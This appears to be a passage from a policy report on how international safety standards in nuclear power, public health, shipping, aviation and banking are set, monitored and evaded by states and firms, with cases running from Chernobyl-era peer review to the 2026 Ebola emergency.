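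Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, thought the opposition was mainly political, and said many countries also feared the cost of refitting old plants. The objection about ratification had some basis, because the US Senate is often slow to approve treaties. But a government that expected to meet the standard anyway would have had less reason to fight it. The EU had put a similar objective into binding law for its members in 2014, so the standard would have required little more of them.

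The parties adopted the Vienna Declaration by consensus on 9 February 2015. Its wording on new plants stayed close to the Swiss text. Countries are to regularly assess the safety of existing plants and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, and their rules are to take the IAEA's standards into account, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). All these principles guide countries only "as appropriate".

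Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quoted Wanner as saying that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved", but he called the outcome a success in his own agency's announcement, ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. Both judgments are defensible. The declaration made old plants a regular subject of the review meetings, and parties reaffirmed it in 2026, but the evidence that they follow it comes mostly from their own reports.

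### Operators that inspect one another

American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because a bad accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them. If damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, American law also requires every reactor owner in the country to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor.

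INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes people who run similar plants elsewhere, watches work in the control room and the maintenance shop. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public doesn't see the ratings, but the chief executives do, and at their annual meeting they learn how their plants compare. A bad rating also costs money, because the mutual insurer that covers damage to American nuclear plants considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

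INPO's peer pressure seems to have worked much better at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, once the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had shut the plant down. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the company to fix it. The NRC closed it in March 1987 after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that the problem lay with senior management, and the top two executives soon left.

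The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) spread this approach abroad after Chernobyl. Operators founded it in 1989, and it runs confidential peer reviews of plants around the world. It has less leverage than INPO because its members don't all share an insurer and some answer to much weaker regulators than the NRC.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes industry groups of this kind as key to better safety in both aviation and nuclear power. American plants ran more reliably in the decades after 1979, but the NRC was also tightening its rules, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO's confidentiality makes its effect even harder to judge. Plant managers will admit more to colleagues who won't publish it, but people living nearby can't find out that INPO rated their plant a 4.

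### The American regulator after May 2025

This leaves much to national regulators, and the United States is now rewriting the rules of its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which other countries have long treated as a model. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which calls for a "total and complete reform" of the NRC's culture, according to Axios' *Trump nuclear orders aim to greatly speed reactor construction* (2025). The NRC must decide within 18 months whether to approve a new reactor and within a year whether an old one can keep running. The order enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can collect from applicants, so a slow review costs the agency money (White House, 2025). It also tells the NRC to cut staff (State of Oklahoma, *Executive Order 14300*).

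The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish revising its rules. Three changes came in the last weeks before that date:

- Companies can now support an application with results from test reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).
- Hearings on disputed applications will start before NRC staff finish their technical review, and most should take about a year (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)).
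- The NRC's independent committee of reactor safety experts will concentrate on new designs and other safety-significant issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

Each of these is reasonable enough on its own, since hearings often did take years and repeating a good test makes little sense. The rule on test reactors deserves the most scrutiny. According to the NRC, applicants still have to show that they meet its requirements, but the order calls for it to look only at new risks, not those the other departments have already dealt with. The Department of Energy's job includes promoting nuclear power, and under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, countries are supposed to keep promotion and regulation apart.

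The most contested proposal, which the NRC made in July 2026, would drop the ALARA principle, under which American nuclear plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already below fixed limits. Suppose a repair would expose a worker to 300 millirem, and a few thousand dollars' worth of shielding would cut that to 100. Both doses are far below the yearly limit of 5,000 millirem for workers, but under ALARA the plant should probably put up the shielding. The proposal would instead require stricter precautions as doses approach the limit.

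NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that this removes ambiguity without lowering standards, and the industry's trade association expects doses to stay low. The association may be right, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, and INPO and WANO both track doses when they assess plants. But the American limit for workers is 2.5 times the yearly average that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends (McDermott, 2026, *Regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The NRC once declined to match the recommendation partly because actual doses were already lower. Kathryn Higley, who heads a scientific council on radiation chartered by Congress, thinks the United States may need to align with other countries if ALARA is dropped. She seems right, because the limit matters much more once nothing requires plants to stay well below it.

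The NRC does not appear to have issued a final radiation rule by early December 2026. In its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports nuclear power, welcomed many of the changes but urged the NRC to publish more about how it reaches decisions and to protect its international reputation.

One of the IAEA's ten principles, equivalent to ALARA, is that protection should be as good as can reasonably be achieved. The United States would have to notify ICAO if it departed from an aviation standard, but it can drop ALARA without notifying the IAEA. Other governments can question American officials at the convention's next review meeting, due in about 2029.

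## How do national health agencies carry out the International Health Regulations?

The International Health Regulations are legally binding, unlike the IAEA's safety standards, but they contain no penalties. If a government hides an outbreak, other governments can complain, take the dispute to WHO's Director-General, or go to arbitration if both sides agree. A government that reports an outbreak promptly may fare worse than one that hides it, because other countries often respond by stopping its flights and turning away its travellers.

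The current Regulations, in force since 2007, replaced the old list of three diseases with a duty to report any event that might threaten health across borders, including chemical and radiation accidents. Governments do nearly all the work of carrying out the Regulations. A nurse in a village clinic has no duties under them, so national law has to specify what she must report and to whom. At the other end of the reporting chain, each country has a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour.

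In May 2026, for example, Britain's focal point told WHO about a severe respiratory illness on a Dutch-flagged cruise ship (WHO, 2026). The same day, a laboratory in South Africa confirmed that one passenger had hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. Argentina, where the voyage began, sent passenger lists to the travellers' home countries through the focal points, according to the physician Céline Gounder.

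### From the first patient to the declaration

An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) went through the whole procedure that same month. The first known suspected patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area where four health workers had died within four days. A response team investigated on 13 May. The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples and found no Ebola, because its standard test cannot detect Bundibugyo, the rarer type of Ebola virus involved. The national laboratory confirmed the virus on 15 May, three weeks after the first symptoms. (WHO (2026), which gives these dates, calls this a four-week gap.)

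Once officials know about an event, Annex 2 of the Regulations gives them four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. The deaths in Mongbwalu were clearly serious, and miners travel a lot, so the DRC was well over the threshold. A bad season of ordinary flu might be serious too, but it is neither unusual nor likely to close borders. Countries must also report even a single case of any of four diseases listed with WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*: smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, and human flu of a new subtype.

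National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify WHO. The latest amendments keep the 24-hour limit, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. Since the 24 hours start only after the assessment, a country can take weeks to notice an outbreak and still notify on time. Wishful thinking can also affect the assessment, because the officials who answer its questions work for the government that will bear the consequences.

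WHO can act on unofficial reports without waiting for a government to notify it. It began monitoring such reports in the 1990s, and the 2005 Regulations gave that work a legal basis. When WHO picks up a rumour, it asks the government to verify it, and the government must send at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the government won't cooperate and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. In the DRC's case, WHO was still following up on the official notification when it described the outbreak in mid-May.

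WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. By 16 May, the DRC had 246 suspected cases of Ebola and 80 suspected deaths, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Two travellers had tested positive in Uganda's capital, Kampala, and there was no approved vaccine for this virus.

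The Director-General normally consults an emergency committee of outside experts before declaring an emergency. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared this one on 17 May after consulting the two countries' health ministers but before any committee had met. He said on 20 May that no Director-General had done that before (WHO (2026)). The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

Three days later WHO issued recommendations. The DRC and Uganda were to screen departing travellers and keep patients and their contacts from going abroad. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) advised other countries not to suspend flights from the two countries or refuse entry to people arriving from them. Such recommendations lapse after three months unless WHO renews them, and it updated those for the DRC in late November. WHO asked each government to report quarterly on how it was carrying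 out the recommendations, but governments can ignore them, and WHO can do little about a bad report.

### Grading your own preparedness

The Bundibugyo virus spread for three weeks before a laboratory identified it, and notification rules cannot help during that time. The Regulations therefore also require each country to build "core capacities", the staff, laboratories and plans to detect and respond to outbreaks, from local clinics up to the capital and at major airports and ports. The original deadline was 2012, but many countries needed extensions, and by 2014 only about a third had told WHO that they met the requirement. Laboratories and trained staff are expensive, and the Regulations call for richer countries to help but do not set an amount.

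Every year each government rates itself from 1 to 5 on 35 indicators in a questionnaire. WHO publishes the scores but does not check them. Suppose a ministry gives itself a 4 for laboratory testing because it has modern equipment and a van that collects samples from every district. A visitor who asks to see last month's samples might find that there are none because the van has had no fuel since spring.

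Since 2016 countries have also been able to invite such visitors, through what WHO calls a Joint External Evaluation. The country first assesses itself, and then a team of foreign experts spends about a week questioning officials and visiting sites before it publishes scores. Governments generally grade themselves higher than the visitors do. One reason is that the ministry filling in the form is often the one that would take the blame for a low score. Honest officials can also overrate their country, because from the capital they see the plans more clearly than the clinics. (A government that wants foreign aid has some reason to do the opposite and look unprepared.)

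Unlike ICAO's members, WHO's members have never accepted compulsory outside evaluation, and the 2024 amendments did not introduce it.

Even an accurate score can leave out an important gap. An evaluator might reasonably have given the provincial laboratory in the DRC credit for having a working Ebola test, but it was the wrong test for this outbreak.

### The penalty for reporting

In November 2021 South African laboratories noticed that a common COVID-19 test was failing to detect one of the virus's genes in many samples. Scientists sequenced the samples and found a variant with an unusually large number of mutations. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November, and the next day Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November WHO named the variant Omicron, and the United States and the EU also announced travel restrictions.

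The travel bans came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at sequencing. The country lost tourists at the start of its summer season, and its researchers warned that cancelled flights were delaying the chemicals they needed to sequence more samples.

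In public health, restrictions on market access therefore penalize countries for performing well. South Africa lost flights because its laboratories worked well, whereas Mexico's airlines faced American restrictions because their government supervised them badly.

Suppose a health minister hears of ten strange pneumonia cases in a country that earns $100 million a month from tourism. If she reports them now, other countries may stop flights for two months, at a cost of $200 million. If she waits a week for better tests, the cases may turn out to be ordinary flu and cost nothing. Waiting is tempting, and if it is a new virus, much of the harm from the lost week will fall on people in other countries. (The numbers are invented.)

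The 2026 epidemic brought similar bans. WHO had advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, because people would then cross at informal points where nobody screens them. The day after the declaration, the United States announced restrictions on visitors from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). Four days later, WHO's recommendations still listed detections of the virus only in the DRC and Uganda.

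Jordan and Canada followed within days. In July the United States stopped even its own citizens from flying home commercially from the DRC until they had spent 21 days in a third country (Polity, *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*, 2026). Uganda, itself on the list of affected countries, closed its border with the DRC (AJMC, *Uganda Closes Its High Traffic Border*, 2026).

At the end of May, Tedros urged these governments to reconsider and warned that travel bans could discourage countries from reporting openly, according to The Express Tribune's *World Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026). The Regulations let governments take stricter measures than WHO recommends if the measures have a scientific basis and are no more restrictive than reasonable alternatives. A government that turns travellers away must give WHO its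 reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the government to reconsider but can't make it lift the ban.

It is hard to know how many outbreaks this penalty has kept hidden, but it clearly does not deter every government. South Africa kept sharing sequences after the Omicron bans, and in 2026 WHO thanked the DRC and Uganda for their frankness about the risk to other countries. But the DRC has had 17 Ebola outbreaks and needs outside help to contain them, so it has an unusually good reason to report. A richer country that thinks it can handle an outbreak alone gains less from telling WHO.

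### The first weeks of COVID-19

At its members' request, WHO set up an Independent Panel to examine how the world had handled COVID-19. The panel, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported in May 2021.

Doctors in Wuhan noticed patients with an unexplained pneumonia in December 2019. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices, which leaked online. WHO learned of the cases the next day from the commission's website and from a disease-alert service that had picked up the leak, rather than from a notification by China's government. WHO formally asked China for verification on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January that there were 44 patients.

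WHO (2026) stresses how fast it moved. It says it asked China for information as soon as it received the first reports, and had alerted the world and published guidance by the time China reported the first death on 11 January. The Panel was more critical, mainly of the procedure, and concluded that the formal steps of notification and declaration were much too slow for a respiratory virus and that the Regulations held back rapid action. The emergency committee split when it met on 22 and 23 January, so Tedros waited until 30 January to declare an emergency. The Panel thought he could have done so about a week earlier.

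The Panel also found that many governments did little when the warning came and wasted most of February. This limits how much a better notification rule could have achieved, although an extra week would have helped the governments that did act, some of them in Asia, where people remembered SARS.

The Panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice, but WHO's members have given it neither power.

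### The 2024 amendments and the American exit

The 2024 amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It covers diseases that are spreading widely between and within countries, or are at high risk of doing so, and that threaten to overwhelm health systems and disrupt economies. Tedros decided that the 2026 Ebola epidemic did not qualify. The amendments also require each country to name an authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations, and create a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for core capacities.

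The 2024 amendments to the Regulations took effect in September 2025 for most countries. A few countries that had rejected an earlier change to the timetable for amendments had until 19 March 2026 to decide whether to accept the new ones, according to WHO (2024).

A new committee of all the countries bound by the Regulations was due to hold its first meeting on 31 August 2026. It can advise and help countries but not punish them. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) argued in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* that the committee's draft rules would give governments too little control over how WHO's own staff apply the Regulations. They wrote for Third World Network, an advocacy group that often sides with developing countries.

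The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The amendments do not let WHO order lockdowns or travel restrictions, although HHS, the US health department, claimed in *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) that they would. WHO's recommendations are still non-binding, and it could not persuade the United States to drop its Ebola travel ban.

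Whether the United States has legally left WHO is disputed. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it paid its dues for the current fiscal year. It gave notice in January 2025, stopped paying, and announced a year later that the exit was complete, with about $260 million still unpaid, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026).

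*Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (Just Security, 2026) argues that the United States cannot leave WHO until it pays its dues. WHO's members seem to be acting on the same view. In May 2026 they agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the dues remain unpaid (Health Policy Watch, *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*), which would make little sense if the country had already left.

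If the United States is still a WHO member, it is bound by the older version of the Regulations, because it rejected only the amendments. If it has left, its obligations are less clear, because the Regulations have no rule for a member that leaves. Non-members can be parties to the Regulations, however, and WHO says two already are. In July 2025 the American government assumed that the amendments would bind it despite its withdrawal unless it rejected them, so it would be awkward for it to argue now that leaving ended its other duties. If an American laboratory found a new type of human flu, the government would probably still have to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.

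The United States and WHO still cooperate in practice. During the hantavirus outbreak, WHO praised its collaboration with the United States and American institutions, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula, but Gounder argued that the United States was outside the system other countries were using. American scientists can still phone colleagues in Geneva, but the government has recalled its staff working with WHO and left WHO's working groups. Informal contact is a poor substitute for these formal ties if it depends on personal connections.

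### Sharing samples for vaccines

Countries would have more reason to report a dangerous virus if they got something in return. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories in 2007 because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

The Pandemic Agreement is meant to offer such a trade. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation, and WHO would distribute them according to need. The agreement passed in committee in May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, and the full World Health Assembly adopted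 it the next day.

The members left the details to an annex, which they have not finished. In May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks, and WHO said that the agreement could not open for signature without the annex. In September, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negotiators were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. That definition would determine which samples a country has to hand over.

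In November the negotiators said they still intended to finish the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex in time for the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). After that, 60 countries have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

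## How do firms and states get round shared standards?

The United States openly rejected the latest health amendments, but most firms and governments that get round a shared standard don't openly reject it. One method is regulatory arbitrage, which means moving a firm, asset or activity to the jurisdiction with the lightest rules or weakest enforcement. For example, the owner of a rusty tanker can register it in a country that seldom inspects its ships. A government can compete for such business by relaxing its oversight. Or it may want to enforce the standard but have too few inspectors, perhaps three for 400 ships.

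A port official who boards the tanker can't easily tell which of these has happened, because in each case the ship has valid papers and faulty pumps. But the cause affects what other countries should do next. They can inspect a tanker wherever it turns up, whatever its owner was trying to avoid. If a government profits from lax oversight, other countries have to make that oversight cost the government more than it earns. If a government can't afford inspectors, threats alone won't produce them. These causes also overlap, since registration fees are easy income for a poor government and inspectors are expensive.

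### Two countries undercutting each other

Suppose countries A and B both earn fees by registering foreign ships. If both inspect properly, each earns $10 million a year. If only A stops inspecting, owners can skip repairs there, so some move their ships from B to A. A then earns $14 million and B $4 million. If B stops inspecting too, the ships spread out evenly again, but both countries have to cut fees to keep them, and each earns $7 million.

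Now suppose European ports turn away ships from any country that doesn't inspect. Owners who trade with Europe leave that country's register, which costs it $6 million a year. The table shows what A earns in each case. (All the numbers are invented.)

| A's inspections | B's inspections | A earns, Europe open to all ($m) | A earns, Europe closed to lax registers ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 10 | 10 |
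| Lax | Strict | 14 | 8 |
| Strict | Lax | 4 | 4 |
| Lax | Lax | 7 | 1 |

While Europe's ports are open to all ships, A earns more by being lax whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both end up with $7 million when they could have had $10 million. People fear this "race to the bottom" when they warn that strict rules will drive away banks, shipowners or AI developers. Once Europe closes its ports to lax registers, A and B both earn more by being strict, even if neither government cares more about safety than before.

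Market size matters a great deal, because a register that gains $4 million by undercutting a strict rival would keep doing so despite a port ban that cost it only $1 million.

David Vogel, in *Trading Up* (1995), called the spread of stricter standards the "California effect". Carmakers selling in California must meet its strict emission limits, and once they build cleaner cars they have less reason to fight the same limits elsewhere. Daniel Drezner, in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), put more weight on governments with large home markets. In his account, global rules work when the United States and the EU agree on them, and rival standards tend to appear when they don't.

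Beth Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, asked whether other countries gain by copying the rules of the leading financial centre. With bank capital rules they often do, because lenders prefer well-capitalised banks. With money laundering rules, a country that hides dirty money gains by not copying them, so the leading centres have to put pressure on it. Shipping is probably closer to money laundering, since much of the damage from a substandard ship falls on another country's coast.

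### Flags of convenience

Every merchant ship is supposed to sail under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is mainly responsible for keeping it up to international standards. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, writes many of those standards. But no binding international framework governs registration itself, according to Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags*.

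Some countries run open registers, which accept ships from owners almost anywhere. Critics call these flags of convenience, because owners often choose them for lighter oversight or lower cost and have little connection to the country. Three open registers, those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, held about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity at the start of 2026, based on figures in UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

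In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled its oil onto French beaches. European governments could not make Liberia inspect its ships better, but those ships had to use European ports. In January 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which set up a common system of port state control, in which officials of the country where a ship calls inspect it themselves. The Paris MoU now has 28 members, including Russia, whose membership is suspended.

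Port inspectors apply the international conventions that their own country has accepted. Under the Paris MoU's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982), they are to give "no more favourable treatment" to ships from countries that have not joined those conventions. An owner therefore gains little in a European port by registering a ship in a country outside those conventions.

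### How a port ranks a flag

The Paris MoU's members don't have enough inspectors to board every ship, so they give each one a risk profile based on factors such as its age, type and record. A high-risk ship is due for inspection five to six months after the last one, and a low-risk ship only after 24 to 36 months, according to the *Selection scheme*. A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the Paris MoU's white list and the flag state has had an IMO audit. Owners lose money when their ships are delayed in port, so a good register can attract them with the prospect of fewer inspections.

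A flag's place on the white, grey or black list depends on how often inspectors have detained its ships over three years. The Paris MoU treats 7% of inspections as the yardstick and allows a margin for luck. For a flag with N inspections, the black list starts above this number of detentions:

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives an upper limit of about 15 detentions (9.7 + 0.5 + 4.9). Inspectors detained them 44 times. To get onto the white list, a flag has to stay below the yardstick by the same margin, which for Cameroon would have meant no more than about four detentions.

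A ship detained for a clearly hazardous fault can't sail until the owner removes the hazard, although inspectors may let it go to a repair yard. The owner also pays for the inspection. A ship with a black-listed flag is banned from the whole region after a third detention within 36 months, or within 24 months if its flag is grey-listed. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second 12 and the third 24, and after that the ban can be permanent. The Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* (2020) stops owners from escaping a ban by switching to a better flag after the last detention.

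Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Over three years, the ten flags on the MoU's black list accounted for about 5% of inspections but 20% of detentions.

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands are all on the white list, so a flag of convenience is no longer a reliable sign of a bad ship. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, also rates the five largest open registers well, giving each at most one negative mark out of 19 in its latest table, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). Port inspections may well have helped, because a register that wants the world's big shipping companies as customers has to keep its ships from being detained in ports such as Rotterdam. But the white list isn't very demanding.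 Panama is on it even though inspectors detained its ships in 5.9% of inspections over the three years, compared with 4% for all ships.

It is harder to say whether ships in general are getting safer. The Paris MoU's detention rate rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, and the organisation found no specific area that explains the rise. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so the rate could have risen because ships got worse or because inspectors got better at picking out unsafe ones. The Tokyo MOU, the equivalent group in the Asia-Pacific, carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025 while its detention rate fell, according to its *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

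### Ships that avoid the ports

Port state control misses ships that pass a country's coast without stopping. Many of these belong to the "shadow fleet", the mostly old tankers that carry Russian, Iranian and other oil in defiance of sanctions. Some don't have a real flag. The IMO listed 580 falsely flagged ships by mid-2026, up from 470 at the end of 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026). The article also cites the data firm Windward's estimate that about 90% of tankers using fraudulent registers are under Western sanctions.

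The countries named on the false papers are often victims. The Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, describes ships that claimed to be from Eswatini, a landlocked country with no ship register. The tanker *Range Vale* used certificates that a fraudulent entity had issued in Zimbabwe's name. After Zimbabwe reported the fraud, the tanker kept sailing under the flag of Sierra Leone. Penalizing Eswatini or Zimbabwe would make no sense, because their governments earned nothing from these ships and were not responsible for overseeing them.

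Pressure on weak and false registers has also pushed some ships towards a government that will protect them. Russia had benefited from keeping the shadow fleet at a distance, but more of the ships moved to its register as other flags became harder to use, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* (2026). This makes it easier to hold Russia legally responsible for the ships, but they are no easier to inspect because they can still avoid European ports and sometimes have military escorts.

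In April 2026 the IMO's legal committee approved the *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026), which recommend better checks on ships and their owners. These should help a small register that wants to know who its customers are, but forgers will ignore the guidelines.

### Russia's leased aircraft

Before 2022, Russian airlines leased hundreds of aircraft from foreign companies. Many were registered in Bermuda, a British territory, which divided their oversight with Russia under an Article 83 *bis* agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered its leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines, and Western sanctions cut off spare parts and technical support.

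Bermuda could no longer tell whether the aircraft were safe. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness* (2022) explains that the system was degrading without current technical data and maintenance approvals. The authority suspended the airworthiness certificates of all the aircraft under the agreement from 23:59 UTC on 12 March. Aircraft in the air at that time lost their certificates on landing, according to its *International Sanctions Press Statement* (2022).

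Under the Chicago Convention, the suspension should have grounded the aircraft. Two days later, Russia allowed its airlines to put them on the Russian register and keep flying at home. Close to 500 are thought to have moved, according to HSToday. An aircraft's registration can move from one country to another, but the Convention doesn't allow two registrations at once, and Bermuda had not given up its registration of these aircraft.

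Russia broke the rules to keep domestic flights going, because following them would have meant losing much of its fleet. It had plenty of inspectors, and it was not trying to attract leasing business, which its actions were destroying.

ICAO confirmed a significant safety concern about Russia on 15 June 2022. A week later, its Council considered breaches of four articles of the Convention over the double registration of aircraft, according to ICAO's *Condemnation of Russian Federation* (2023). The Council then reported the matter to the Assembly, which is its strongest power over a government. The safety concern was still unresolved in February 2023.

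Access to a market gives leverage only while a government can still keep that access by complying. The EU added 21 Russian airlines to its Air Safety List on 11 April (Agence Europe's *European Commission adds 21 Russian airlines to EU Air Safety List*), and another, I Fly, in June (European Commission's *Aviation safety* (2022)). But it had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines in February because of the war, so the safety ban took almost nothing more from them. In the table's terms, Russia had lost the $6 million whether it was strict or lax, so it earned more by being lax.

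The aircraft's owners could act more directly by having the planes seized when they left Russia. By 11 April, 78 had been seized at foreign airports, according to AIN's *European Commission Blacklists 21 Russian Airlines* (2022). This gave Russian airlines a good reason to keep the rest at home, where any decline in maintenance would mainly endanger Russian passengers.

### Do banks go where the rules are light?

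Money is easier to move than ships or aircraft. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) examined whether banks send it to countries with lighter rules. The paper used data on the foreign claims, mostly loans and investments, that banks from 26 countries held in 120 others. These claims grew from $1.3 trillion in 1990 to almost $34 trillion in 2007.

"Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows" (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) found strong evidence that banks had moved funds to countries with fewer regulations. The link was significantly stronger when the receiving country was a developed one that protected property and creditors well. A likely reason is that banks still want courts that will make borrowers repay, even if they like a relaxed supervisor. This suggests that the countries best placed to win business by loosening their rules are rich ones,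 many of which sit on the Basel Committee.

A bank can also keep its head office where it is and take more risk abroad. *When the cat's away the mice will play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) examined lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 European countries. Banks tended to have lower lending standards abroad if their home country tightly restricted their other activities, such as dealing in securities, or if competitors could easily enter their home market. Higher capital requirements at home were also associated with lower standards abroad, but more weakly. All three associations were stronger when the home supervisor was less efficient.

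If Austria stopped its banks from trading in shares, a bank that wanted to keep its profits up might lend to shakier companies through its Bulgarian subsidiary. Austria's banks would look safer at home while Bulgaria took on more of the risk. This is a good reason for the home supervisor to watch the whole banking group. But the study doesn't prove that strict rules cause risky lending, because a country may have tightened its rules when its banks were already reckless.

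Moving to a country with weaker rules isn't always harmful. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 deals in which a bank took majority control of one in another country. The buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than those of the banks they bought. They might have been escaping their own supervisors or bringing better management to badly run banks. Karolyi and Taboada lean towards the second explanation, partly because of how share prices reacted. But share prices can't settle the question, because shareholders can also gain when a bank takes risks that taxpayers will end up covering.

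The data in the studies by Houston and Ongena end around the 2008 crisis, after which governments tightened their rules. Ichiue attributes about half of the fall in banks' foreign claims, relative to GDP, between 2007 and 2013 to regulatory changes. Home-country rules mattered more than host-country rules. Stricter rules at home can therefore also make banks retreat from foreign markets.

### Governments that fall behind

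A country can also fall short of a standard without any firm relocating. In aviation, a government that has never notified ICAO of a difference may not have checked for any. If an official needed ten minutes to compare each of ICAO's 12,000 or so rules and procedures with national law, the job would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year, and ICAO keeps amending the rules. Foreign authorities can't plan around a difference they don't know about, and they may learn of it only from an audit or an accident.

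In 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant". Most of the 14 parts that the reviewers examined were fine, but one of the worst problems was a deliberate exemption for derivatives, contracts that a company might use to fix the price of fuel or foreign currency. If the company gets into trouble, the contract loses value for the bank, and the Basel standard requires banks to hold capital against that risk. The EU let banks leave out many contracts with companies, pension funds and governments, which kept the contracts cheaper for those customers. It retained the exemption when it rewrote its capital rules in 2024, ten years after the grade.

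The three largest Western banking jurisdictions have also been out of step on the final parts of Basel III:

- The EU has applied most of them since January 2025, but postponed the rules on banks' trading to January 2027.
- Britain chose 1 January 2027 as its start date, with an extra year for banks that use their own models to measure trading risk.
- The United States still had only a proposal in May 2026.

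Both the EU and Britain gave uncertainty about American plans as a reason for delay. Neither wanted its banks to hold more capital than their competitors in New York. The threat of exclusion that worked on Japan in 1987 is not much use here, since it is hard to imagine Britain or the EU expelling American banks because the United States is late.

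## What happens when a leading country's own regulator fails?

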